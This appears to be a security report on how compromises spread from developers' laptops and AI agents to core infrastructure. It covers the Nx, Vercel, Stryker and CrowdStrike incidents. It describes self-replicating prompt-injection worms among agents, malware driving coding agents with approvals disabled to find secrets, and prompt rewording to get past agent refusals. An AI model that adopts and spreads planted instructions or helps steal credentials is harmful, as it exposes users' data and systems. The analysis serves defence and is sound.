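A bigger network isn't necessarily a more exposed one. Freitas, Wicker and colleagues (2020), in *D2M*, ran simulated attackers on three real login graphs and measured how often they reached the domain controller, the server that checks logins for the whole network:

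| Network | Machines | Average links per machine | Attacks that reached the domain controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, smaller | 100 | 5.6 | 52.5% |
| Microsoft, larger | 2,039 | 3.8 | 0.5% |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | 14,813 | 30.2 | 97.6% |

The attack success rate rose with the number of links per machine but didn't track network size. When the simulation made administrator credentials scarce, no attack succeeded in the smallest network, but the success rate at Los Alamos barely changed. Three networks are too few to establish a rule. The researchers also didn't know where the real administrator credentials were and placed them at random, so the percentages don't measure how safe these organisations were.

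### Which links do an agent's tokens add?

These studies are older than today's agents, but the same kind of graph can include agents. Suppose an engineer at the invented company connects an agent on their laptop to the issue tracker, the documentation store and a cloud database. Each connection leaves a token on the laptop, which adds an arrow from the laptop to that service.

Such an arrow can last longer than the ones from Powell's login sessions, because a session's credential usually disappears when the administrator logs out or the machine restarts, while a static token still works when the engineer is on holiday. Many of the new arrows also lead to outside services, which a graph built from Windows login records doesn't show. A company with an accurate map of its own network might therefore still miss most of the arrows its agents have added.

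An arrow's importance depends on what the token permits. A token that can only read documentation gives an attacker no further access, unless a document contains a password. A token with administrator rights in the cloud account lets an attacker bypass the repository and the build system. Suppose ten of the 1,000 engineers have given their agents such a token. With the same invented 0.2% monthly risk per laptop, the probability that an attacker compromises at least one of those ten laptops within a year is 1 − 0.998¹²⁰, or about 21%. This is seven times the 3% for the longer route under a shared configuration, although only 1% of the laptops hold such a token.

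If the company stores every user's tokens on a central tool server, that server can reach everything that any of its users can reach through it. An intruder who controls the server gets that access without compromising a second laptop.

### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

An attack can also spread between agents without a stolen credential. An attacker can plant an instruction for an agent to copy that same instruction into whatever it writes next. Another agent that reads the resulting message or file may do the same. Security researchers call this a worm, after programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. An agent is "infected" if it has adopted the instruction and can pass it on.

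Whether an outbreak fades or grows depends on how many new cases each case causes. Suppose an infected agent writes to a file that 20 other agents read, and each reader becomes infected with probability 4%. The agent causes 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 new cases on average. Those cause 0.64 more, which cause 0.51 more, and so on. Counting the first agent, the average outbreak infects 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, however large the company is.

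At 6%, each case causes 1.2 new ones on average, so the outbreak can keep growing until it runs short of uninfected agents. If agents become infected independently, about two in three such outbreaks die out early by chance. In a company of 1,000 agents, where each infected agent reaches 20 others at random, an outbreak that takes off would infect about 310. It would stop there because more and more copies would reach agents that already had the instruction.

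*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) expresses the threshold as a number of contacts. If an encounter passes the instruction on with probability p, the infection tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/p others. That is more than 25 others at 4%, and about 17 at 6%. The layout of a company's shared files and channels therefore matters as much as the model. In a team of ten, each agent has nine possible readers, so the instruction has to work on more than 11% of them to keep spreading. In a channel that all 1,000 agents read, a success rate just above 0.1% is enough.

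Like the calculation for the laptops, this one assumes that agents fail independently. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the independent model only as a baseline, because shared prompts and common model versions can make agents fail together. An average success rate can hide this, as it can with repeated attempts on one agent. If one wording in 25 works on every agent that uses the same model and the others never work, the average is still 4%, but with 20 readers that one wording causes 20 new cases for each existing one.

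Harm can also spread without any agent obeying a planted instruction. If an agent writes a wrong server address in a shared document, other agents may assume it is correct and copy it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) compares this with a fabricated legal citation that lawyers repeat because they trust whoever cited it before. Training a model to resist planted instructions does not stop this kind of error from spreading, because the text contains no instruction.

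### From the 2024 experiments to shared memory

Researchers built the first such worms for language-model agents in 2024. The best known is Morris II, named after the 1988 internet worm. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that the researchers planted a self-copying prompt in an email. An assistant retrieved the prompt while looking up old emails to help write a new one, then leaked data and forwarded the prompt to the next assistant. Another experiment, Prompt Infection, passed instructions between agents within a single system. Both experiments showed that the mechanism could work, but they used earlier models.

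Later work looked at agents that keep files and memory. In MURMUR (2025), Patlan and colleagues studied a shared assistant in which text from one user could affect another. The worm in *AgentWorm* (2026) wrote itself into the agent's instruction file, so the agent loaded it at the start of every session. An agent that resisted one request might give in to a different wording in a later conversation. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that survived restarts and spread between different agent programs through similar instruction files.

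Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether an idea or an action could pass along a chain of agents. Two agents exchanged messages and then lost their conversation, so an infection lasted only if the receiving agent had saved it in a file. They used a language model to rewrite the planted text over many generations and kept the versions that spread best. The payloads included a cryptocurrency advertisement and a command to run an unknown installation script.

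In tests of these action payloads, agents that saved the text in the file they load at startup infected the next agent in 55% of encounters. Agents that saved it elsewhere did so in only 17%, mostly because they ignored it when they next started. By the 1/p rule, the infection grows if each agent that saves the text in the startup file meets at least two others, or at least six if agents save it elsewhere.

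Some models resisted the text completely. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused it even when the researchers had placed it in the agent's own startup file, and warned the other agent about it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so more capable models weren't always safer. Agents with a coding task spread the text less, often because they focused on the project and didn't pass it on. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in the agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all infections, even after the researchers tried to evolve text that would overcome it. In some cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that the risk was real but limited for now.

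In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each assistant worked for one person, kept a private memory, and could not message the others. The assistants were connected only by the ordinary files their users exchanged. The attack began when an assistant read a report containing a planted instruction and stored the instruction in memory. It later put the instruction into an unrelated document, which a colleague's assistant then read.

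Assistants tend to summarise and reword text, which damages an instruction as it passes between them. In the main test, the attackers avoided this by getting each infected assistant to send its new documents to a server they controlled, which inserted an intact copy of the attack and returned the documents. Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants sent their documents, so the attackers also obtained the contents.

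The researchers tested the attack on four models in 36 simulated workplaces and households with 3–12 assistants each. One planted file led 98% of assistants running DeepSeek-V4-Pro to adopt the attacker's goal, compared with 38% of those running GPT-5.6 Luna. The goals ranged from preferring a brand to repeatedly running the attacker's software. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted files, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B.

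In the larger simulations, each assistant infected early passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, which is above the threshold. But 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the spread. The assistants that spread it most were the ones whose documents the most colleagues read. In one run, a single file caused 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory wouldn't end such an outbreak, because a file still in circulation could reinfect the assistant.

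Several conditions of the test favoured the attacker. All the assistants in a run used the same model, and the researchers had tuned the attack to that model in advance. Tuning it to GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development runs. A similar search against Grok 4.6 had made little progress when the researchers stopped it after 571 runs because of the cost. The agent program, OpenClaw, didn't screen what went into memory and by default let assistants contact any public server. An assistant that read an infected document adopted the goal 69–100% of the time, depending on the model. In tests of prompt injection on Anthropic's models, attacks succeeded only a few per cent of the time. The models, scenarios and tuning effort all differed, so it isn't clear which figure is closer to what would happen in an ordinary office.

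### Has this happened outside a test?

There is little sign so far of a large outbreak among real agents. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that it had found self-copying prompt injections in June, while training GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) describes one example, an email that asked an assistant to quote the whole message in its reply, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The reply then carried the request to the next reader. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no impact outside simulated tool calls. OpenAI now trains its models against such injections.

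The largest natural experiment is probably Moltbook, a social network that had tens of thousands of AI agents at its peak. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts on the site with prompt injections aimed at AI readers within 72 hours. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading text in the site's activity, but no evidence that any had been very successful. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that agents were more likely to object to posts with risky instructions than to other posts.

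Papadopoulos and colleagues also built their own copy of the site, where the methods that had worked in direct conversations failed. The agents were more suspicious of posts on a social network, and unrelated posts diluted the planted text. The only attack with moderate success was a hybrid that worked on one model and relied on a conventional malicious script to overwrite the agent's startup file.

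Moltbook is weaker evidence about what would happen in a company's shared folder, because agents on a social network read posts from strangers and don't have to act on them. An agent at work reads a colleague's document because its user asked it to, and it usually has good reason to trust the contents.

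## How have compromised devices led attackers to core infrastructure?

Instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent have so far done little damage outside tests. Stolen credentials have done much more, and attackers have repeatedly used them to get from one person's device to systems that a whole organisation depends on. Investigators or the companies involved have published most of the attacker's route for three such intrusions in 2025 and 2026. AI tools appear in all three, but no published account describes the attacker getting in by planting text for an agent to read.

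### The poisoned Nx update

Nx is a free tool for building and testing large software projects. Programmers install it about six million times a week from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. In August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx to npm.

In *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the attack, Strumpflohner traces it to an automated job that checked pull request titles. Anyone could open a pull request, and the job passed the title to a shell without removing any commands from it. The job also ran with the rights of Nx's repository, even when an outsider triggered it. The attacker put commands in a title and got a token that could change the repository. The attacker then used that token to start Nx's publishing job with a substitute script, which read the credential for releasing new versions on npm.

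This step closely resembles prompt injection, although it involved no AI. Nx's automated job was the confused deputy. A read-only token would have stopped the attacker from changing the repository. GitHub made read-only tokens the default for new repositories in February 2023 but left older repositories, including Nx's, on the previous setting.

The next boundary was the update channel between npm and developers' machines. The malicious versions stayed on npm for four hours. They lacked the signed record that shows where a package was built, which is how Nx knew they hadn't come from its build system. But npm lets people install packages without that record. When a developer installed one of these versions, its install script ran with the developer's permissions. A package manager that refuses to run install scripts would have blocked the script.

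The script copied environment variables and tokens for GitHub and npm. It also started any AI coding agent it found, with approval prompts switched off, and instructed the agent to list files that might contain secrets. It then used the developer's GitHub login to publish everything it had collected in a new public repository.

GitGuardian (2025), which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories. About half still worked when GitGuardian checked. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, reports more than 1,700 users with leaked secrets.

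GitHub took the repositories down, but that didn't cancel the credentials in them. More than 24 hours later, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk.

Meanwhile, attackers used the tokens that still worked to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories, from at least 480 accounts, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. GitGuardian found 11,168 valid secrets in them, roughly ten for every valid secret in the first batch. Revoking the tokens earlier would have prevented much of this credential chaining.

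### How much did AI add to the Nx attack?

The malware needed an AI agent on the victim's machine, and many victims didn't have one. GitGuardian found agents or similar tools on 33% of the compromised systems, while Wiz put the share at roughly 50%. GitGuardian also reported that the malware tried to use an agent on 366 systems, and only 95 of them produced the requested list of files.

GitGuardian suggests that many of the tools refused because the request looked like credential theft. Refusals were only part of the reason, though. Wiz found that Anthropic's Claude rejected almost a quarter of requests. Google's Gemini refused less often, but a default setting confined it to the project folder in almost a quarter of its cases. Some agents had no working login or had run out of credit. Others searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

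The attacker reworded the request during the attack, using at least three versions. One described the search as an authorised penetration test, meaning an attempt to break into a system with the owner's permission. That wording led to more refusals.

The agents' searches produced stolen data in less than a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the more than 20,000 files the attackers obtained this way, while GitGuardian counted over 1,100 valid secrets from the first phase. The two companies analysed different samples, but the agents probably found less than a tenth of the valid secrets. Most victims would have lost the same GitHub and npm tokens if the malware had not used AI.

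### From a GitHub token to a cloud administrator

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes one of the victims, an unnamed company whose case was investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. An employee opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, which downloaded the poisoned update. The malware stole and published a personal access token, a credential that lets a program act as the employee on GitHub.

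Whoever poisoned Nx tried the token the same day. Two days after the infection, a group Google calls UNC6426 was exploring the company's GitHub environment. Google treats the two groups as separate. The token was public, so UNC6426 could have found it without any contact with the first group.

From there, the attackers followed the same line as in the invented company, from laptop to repository to build system to cloud account.

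The stolen token let the attackers cross the trust boundary between the laptop and the company's repositories. If the token had expired quickly and covered only the repositories the employee was working on, they could have done less with it.

UNC6426 then moved from the repositories into the build system, using a tool that adds malicious jobs to a build pipeline and extracts the secrets available to the pipeline. The tool exposed the credentials of a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. It would probably have failed if a second person had needed to approve any new job before the job could use secrets.

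The company had connected GitHub to Amazon's cloud, AWS, through OpenID Connect. This is a standard, built on OAuth, that lets one service confirm an identity to another. It saves companies from keeping a permanent AWS key in the build system, where somebody could steal it. The process has four steps:

1. A build job starts on GitHub and asks GitHub for a signed statement of where it comes from, including the repository and branch.
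2. The job sends this statement to AWS and names the role it wants to use.
3. AWS checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the conditions that the company has set for the role.
4. AWS gives the job a temporary credential with the role's permissions.

These checks establish where a job comes from, but not whether the person who started it meant harm. An attacker who can run jobs in the right repository can therefore get genuine AWS credentials without stealing an AWS key, as UNC6426 did with the service account. A stricter condition could have limited the role to a branch where every change needs a second person's approval.

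The role's own permissions allowed the last step. The build system used the role to set up cloud resources from templates, and the role could also create other roles. UNC6426 submitted a template only to create a new role with full administrator rights, and AWS carried out the request. Less than 72 hours after the infection, the attackers controlled the company's AWS account.

The attackers copied files from the company's storage, decrypted application keys, and shut down production servers and databases. They also renamed all its internal repositories and made them public. The company noticed the activity three days after the infection and quickly removed the attackers' access.

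Google Cloud concludes that removing the role's standing permission to create administrators would have significantly delayed or blocked the attackers. An alert about the new role could also have helped, but only if someone had acted on it very quickly, because the damage came so soon after the new role.

The flaw wasn't in OpenID Connect itself, which Nx adopted after the attack so it would no longer need an npm token that somebody could steal. Nx also began requiring a person to confirm each release with a second login factor, so control of the repository is no longer enough to publish a package.

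In Google's detailed account of the case, AI appears only in the search of the employee's computer, not in any later step. But Google's summary describes attackers who used language models to automate both credential theft and the move to full cloud administration. Wiz found that the malware took GitHub tokens directly, so the attackers probably didn't need AI to get the token in this case.

### From a developer's personal device to stolen cryptocurrency

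An attack on a cryptocurrency organisation in 2025 also began with a developer. Google Cloud attributes it, with moderate confidence, to UNC4899, a group working for the North Korean state. The attackers invited the developer to collaborate on an open-source project and got them to download an archive file to a personal device. The developer then sent the file to a work computer using AirDrop, Apple's system for direct transfers between nearby devices.

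The developer opened the archive in an AI-assisted code editor and eventually ran malicious code hidden inside. The code started a program disguised as the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes, software that runs an organisation's programs across many servers. This program gave the attackers remote access to the work computer.

Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which are meant to isolate them from one another and from the server underneath. One or more containers that run together form a pod. The attackers passed through several such boundaries on their way to the customer database:

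| Boundary crossed | What let the attackers through | What could have stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Personal device to work computer | AirDrop transfers to a company machine | Blocking direct transfers on company machines |
| Work computer to cloud environment | Probably active logins and credentials on the computer | Checking the device's security before allowing access |
| Cloud environment to a guarded entry server | Permission to change the server's multi-factor login setting | Keeping that permission from ordinary accounts |
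| Kubernetes to the build system's account | Permission to edit settings so that the account's token appeared in logs | Restricting who can edit those settings |
| Build system's account to a sensitive network pod | A token with very broad rights, and a pod running in privileged mode | A narrower account and a ban on privileged pods |
| Customer-management program to production database | An unchanging database password stored in an environment variable | Short-lived database credentials |
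| Database to customers' accounts | Permission to change passwords and multi-factor settings | Separate approval for changes to login details |

Once inside the database, the attackers reset the passwords of several high-value accounts and replaced their multi-factor authentication secrets. They then logged in as those customers and withdrew several million dollars in cryptocurrency.

Short-lived credentials might not have been enough by themselves, because they protect much better against an attacker who copies a password and leaves than against one who still has access to the system. The build account's token expired, but the attackers kept their access by installing a backdoor in the sensitive pod. Similarly, an attacker who controls a program that can request new database credentials may be able to request them too.

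The organisation had given the build account administrator rights over the cluster. Investigators found that the attackers probably didn't need to exploit a kernel flaw to escape the container, because those rights produced much the same result. As in the UNC6426 case, the decisive permissions belonged to an automation account.

The AI-assisted editor's role is unclear. Google says the developer was using it when they handled the archive and eventually ran the code. It doesn't say whether the AI suggested running the code, ran it by itself or read an instruction planted in the archive. An agent asked to examine an unfamiliar project might run part of it, but a developer can also do that by pressing a button in an ordinary editor. The case is good evidence that attackers can reach core infrastructure through a developer's computer, but it isn't evidence that an AI agent helped them do so.

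Google recommends watching for code editors that start unexpected command-line tools, which could catch this kind of attack whether or not an agent is involved. But coding agents routinely start command-line tools, so a company that uses them would need a more precise rule.

### Vercel and the "Allow All" permission

In April 2026 the cloud-hosting company Vercel disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems. The attacker started at Context.ai, a company that makes AI agents, and reached Vercel's systems through a Vercel employee's account.

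The first step is the least certain. According to Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026), an infostealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February, after the employee searched for cheats for the game Roblox. Infostealers are programs that copy saved passwords, browser sessions and other credentials. The stolen data included logins for the employee's Google account and several services that developers use.

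Hudson Rock calls this the likely origin, partly because it had no record of any other infostealer infection at Context.ai. The inference is reasonable, but a database of stolen credentials doesn't cover every infection. Hudson Rock also says the infected computer had access to Context.ai's projects on Vercel. Access to a customer's projects wouldn't normally let an attacker into Vercel's internal systems, and Vercel describes a different route.

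Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that somebody gained unauthorised access to the company's AWS environment in March, but doesn't mention an infected computer. If the attacker used the employee's saved credentials, revoking them promptly would have stopped the attack there. Hudson Rock, which had obtained the credentials more than a month before it published its findings, argues that quick revocation would have prevented everything that followed. Hudson Rock has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a service that finds such credentials.

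The agents in Context.ai's AI Office Suite needed OAuth tokens from users to act in those users' other applications. The intruder in Context.ai's AWS environment probably stole some of these tokens from a central store, exposing users at many organisations. One token gave access to Vercel's Google Workspace, which the company used for email, documents and accounts.

Context.ai detected the intrusion in March, brought in investigators and later closed the AWS environment. It informed one customer it had identified as affected. It didn't conclude until April, after receiving information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. Closing the environment wouldn't necessarily cancel tokens already copied. Revoking every token after the March intrusion would have protected users from any theft the investigation had missed.

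The boundary between Context.ai and Vercel's Google Workspace depended on an employee's decision. At least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this. An administrator could have prevented it by requiring approval for outside applications or limiting them to narrow permissions. Multi-factor authentication usually doesn't stop token theft, because the user has already logged in when the service issues the token. Trend Micro says trust granted through OAuth can create routes that bypass traditional defences at the edge of a company's network.

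Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's Google account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker moved into an internal environment. Vercel hasn't fully explained how these steps worked. Requiring a separate check when someone used the employee's Vercel account from an unfamiliar device might have interrupted the attack, depending on what protections Vercel already had.

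The attacker then read environment variables that customers had stored on Vercel. Customers can mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anybody from reading its value later, but the attacker could decrypt variables without that mark. If Vercel had treated every variable as sensitive by default, the attacker would probably have obtained much less in this last step. Vercel has since strengthened its defaults and told affected customers to replace their keys.

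Vercel says a limited subset of customers was affected, with a small number found later. Vercel and several other companies checked the npm packages Vercel publishes and found no tampering. A malicious release could have started another attack like the one on Nx, because Vercel maintains Next.js, a very widely used framework for building websites. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reports that Vercel and Context.ai each put at least some of the blame on the other. Both have a point. Context.ai lost the token, but the token was so useful because of the access the employee had granted and Vercel had allowed.

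AI contributed indirectly in this case. Users gave Context.ai broad access so that its agents could act for them, and the attacker stole that access. Neither company has described an agent misbehaving or following a malicious instruction. A calendar application with the same permissions could have led to the same result, though people have less reason to give one such broad access.

AI may also have helped the attacker. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected this because the attacker moved with "surprising velocity" and knew Vercel's systems well. Speed is weak evidence, since a skilled person with prepared scripts can also move quickly. The attacker's identity is uncertain too. Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility, but a Google analyst thought this was probably an impostor.

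Rauch later said that the malicious activity extended beyond Context.ai. According to CyberScoop, Vercel and its partners had analysed nearly a petabyte of logs. Rauch said there were signs that malware on other computers was searching for keys to Vercel accounts and other services. Vercel says the compromises of this second group of customer accounts appear unrelated to the April incident and don't seem to have started on its own systems.

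### Stolen tokens later in 2026

Similar thefts continued through the year. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) describes a case that began with an attack on TanStack, a group of popular JavaScript packages. Somebody used a stolen GitHub token from a former employee's account to copy about 170 private repositories of the security company CrowdSec. If the employee had already left by then, removing the account's access on their last day would have prevented the theft.

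AI services have also given attackers a new kind of credential to steal. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers have been collecting access tokens for AI models and using them for "LLM-jacking", or running a model at the victim's expense. Malware that finds such a token on a laptop can usually find the laptop's other credentials too, so the theft may expose more than the AI service.

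Mandiant (2026) reports that attackers shifted during the year from asking chatbots for advice to having agents carry out several stages of an attack. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the intrusion involved about 17,600 recorded actions, which gives some idea of how many attempts an agent can make.

UNC6426 took up to three days to get from a GitHub token to administrator access in the cloud. The attackers may have spent much of that time finding the token, exploring the company's systems and deciding what to try. An AI agent could do some of this faster, leaving defenders less time to revoke the token.

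### How representative are these cases?

Mandiant's cloud investigations from the second half of 2025 give some idea of how common each kind of entry is. They cover incidents involving major cloud platforms and hosted software. Google Cloud puts identity problems behind the initial access in 83% of them, but it uses a broad definition of identity:

| How the attacker first got in | Share of cases |
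|---|---|
| Identity: phishing by phone, email or other means | 31% |
| Identity: a compromised third party | 21% |
| Identity: stolen credentials | 21% |
| Identity: malicious insider | 7% |
| Identity: compromised software package | 3% |
| Misconfiguration | 7% |
| Exploited software vulnerability | 2% |
| Other | 8% |

The UNC6426 intrusion began with a compromised software package, a route used in only 3% of the cases. The later Vercel incident most resembles the cases involving a compromised third party, which were seven times as common. In Google's main example of those, thieves stole OAuth tokens for an application called Salesloft Drift and used them to copy customer data from many companies. To prevent the most common kinds of intrusion, a company should therefore focus more on phone calls to its help desk and the outside applications it has approved than on poisoned packages.

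The figures were very different in a separate sample of incidents on Google's own cloud during the same six months. Attackers got in through vulnerable software in 44.5% of cases, weak or missing credentials in 27.2% and misconfiguration in 21%. Software flaws had accounted for only 2.9% in the previous six months, so the mix of entry routes can change quickly.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers all of Mandiant's investigations from 2025, including those that didn't involve the cloud. Exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in, at 32%, followed by phishing by phone, at 11%. SecurityWeek reports that stolen credentials accounted for 9%. Vulnerabilities probably matter less in Mandiant's cloud cases because the provider of a hosted service usually maintains the software, so the customer's accounts are the easier target.

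Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) states that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations. This figure measures something different from Mandiant's 83%. An attacker who enters through a software flaw and later steals an administrator's password would count towards the 90% but not the 83%.

None of these categories shows how many intrusions began on an employee's device or how often an AI agent was present. A stolen credential, for example, may have come from an infected laptop, a public repository or another company's breach. In one of Mandiant's cases, the attacker used AWS keys that had probably leaked from a password manager provider in 2022.

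Incident-response firms also see a selected group of cases. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) is based on the firm's investigations of targeted attacks. A company whose antivirus software removes a malicious file from one laptop rarely hires outside investigators, and is even less likely to publish an account of the incident.

This selection can make attacks that spread from a device to the core look far more common than they are. Suppose attackers compromise 1,000 devices and reach core infrastructure from 30 of them (3%). If 10% of those 30 cases become public, but only 0.1% of the other 970 do, readers will see three cases that reached the core and about one that didn't. From those cases alone, they would conclude that about three in four compromised devices lead to the core.

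The data stolen in the Nx attack was public, so outsiders could count even the victims who never came forward, which is rarely possible. More than 1,700 users had secrets leaked. Google has described one case, about 0.06% of 1,700, in which the attackers went on to control a cloud account. The true share is probably higher, since Google's client is anonymous and other companies with the same experience had little reason to announce it. Attackers reached private source code much more often. Private repositories became public in at least 480 accounts, about two-thirds of which belonged to organisations.

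Some serious intrusions are missing from the record because the victim never noticed them. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 34% of victims learned of the intrusion from someone outside the organisation, according to SecurityWeek. After the Nx attack, Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations whose data had leaked. The vast majority said this was their first sign that the attack had affected them.

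## When does central management become a single point of failure?

The attackers in these intrusions had to move from a device to the core, usually one credential at a time. A management plane already connects to every device to send it commands and updates. Anyone who takes over the management plane can skip most of those steps, and an administrator's mistake can spread through the same connections.

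Suppose the invented company has one service that manages its 1,000 laptops and another that manages the agents on them. The two services have much in common:

| Function | For a laptop | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Registers the laptop as the company's | Gives the agent an identity and an owner |
| Policy | Requires disk encryption and a screen lock | Sets which actions need a person's approval |
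| Updates | Installs programs and security patches | Changes the agent's version, model or standing instructions |
| Allowed tools | Lists the programs people may install | Lists the tool servers the agent may use |
| Credentials | Installs certificates for the company's network | Issues and revokes tokens |
| Remote commands | Locks the laptop, erases it or runs a script on it | Stops the agent |

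During enrolment, the laptop receives a means of recognising the service later, typically a certificate. It then contacts the service regularly and carries out any waiting instructions. The laptop verifies that an instruction came from the service, but not which administrator gave it or why. The service authorises the administrator before the laptop receives the instruction.

Many of these instructions can't depend on the laptop user's approval. Companies remotely wipe stolen laptops, and a thief would refuse. If 1,000 people each had to accept a security patch, some would put it off for weeks. Nearly all the checking therefore has to happen inside the service, before it sends an instruction.

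Central management failed through an administrator account at Stryker, a configuration file at CrowdStrike, and the channel for publishing new releases at Cline. AI agents played no known part in the Stryker or CrowdStrike failures.

### An administrator account at Stryker

On 11 March 2026, attackers erased many computers and phones at Stryker, an American surgical equipment maker with 56,000 employees. Krebs on Security (2026) reported the same day that Handala, a group linked to Iran's intelligence agencies, had claimed responsibility.

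Attackers who want to destroy data usually use malware. A source told Krebs on Security that these attackers appeared to have used the ordinary remote-wipe command in Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that companies use to manage their devices. According to later reports summarised by the security company SOCRadar, the attackers compromised an administrator account and used it to create a new global administrator account, which has the widest powers over a company's Microsoft services. One source told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC.

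Handala claimed more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. It had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but the lower figure rests on one anonymous source. ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* describes the administrator accounts similarly, though Stryker hasn't confirmed the full sequence. How the attackers got the first account also isn't public.

The wipe reached some devices that Stryker didn't own. An employee told the *Irish Examiner* that anyone with Microsoft Outlook on a personal phone had lost the phone's contents. Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland. According to MedTech Dive, the attack shut down ordering, shipping and manufacturing for weeks. Stryker's sales staff took orders by hand where they could, and some operations that needed personalised implants had to be rescheduled because of shipping delays. MassDevice reports that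 Stryker's factories were fully operational again by 9 April and that the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter results.

Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) at first ruled out malware. On 23 March the company corrected this, saying the attackers had used a malicious file that hid their activity but couldn't spread. Stryker's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed the same day, adds that the disruption went beyond the company's Microsoft systems. Early descriptions of an attack with no malware were therefore wrong, but the wipe seems to have relied on a legitimate command, which antivirus software has little reason to block.

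Stryker's connected medical products kept working throughout. They ran on separate systems, some of them in Amazon's and Google's clouds, so an intruder with full control of the office devices couldn't use it to switch off hospital equipment.

### A configuration file at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's Falcon security program runs on customers' devices and receives frequent instructions from CrowdStrike's cloud. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a configuration file that crashed Windows. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file had by then affected about 8.5 million devices. These were under 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. Geller (2026), a reporter at Cybersecurity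 Dive, puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that had 21 fields, when Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for months, because every rule until then had accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never needed to read a 21st value. One of the rules CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July required a particular value there. Falcon tried to read it, went past the end of the list and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too. The file had passed CrowdStrike's automatic check, which was written as if Falcon would supply 21 values.

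CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to configuration files, which CrowdStrike treated as data and delivered quickly so that Falcon could recognise new attack methods. A customer on an older version could therefore still receive the faulty file if that version supported the new type of rule.

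CrowdStrike has since added staged release for these files and lets customers decide when and where to install them. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires security companies in its partner programme to update devices gradually and watch for problems. Microsoft is also working with these companies to move security software out of the kernel, so that a crash would do less damage. Geller reported in March 2026 that this work was still at an early stage and could take years. Security software is slower and easier for malware to tamper with when it runs outside the kernel, so some of it will probably stay in the kernel.

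### A release channel at Cline

A software vendor's release channel gives it similar power over devices, even if its customers don't think of it as a management system. Cline is a coding agent distributed through npm. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a compromised publishing token to release a tampered version, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026). The program itself was unchanged, but a new installation script installed OpenClaw, a second AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

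The Hacker News (2026) cites a count of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. Cline normally had around 90,000 downloads a week, according to a report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, which works out at about 4,300 every eight hours, so the tampered version seems to have been downloaded at the usual rate. It did little harm because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the script didn't start its background service. With the same token, an attacker could have installed malware that ran with each developer's permissions.

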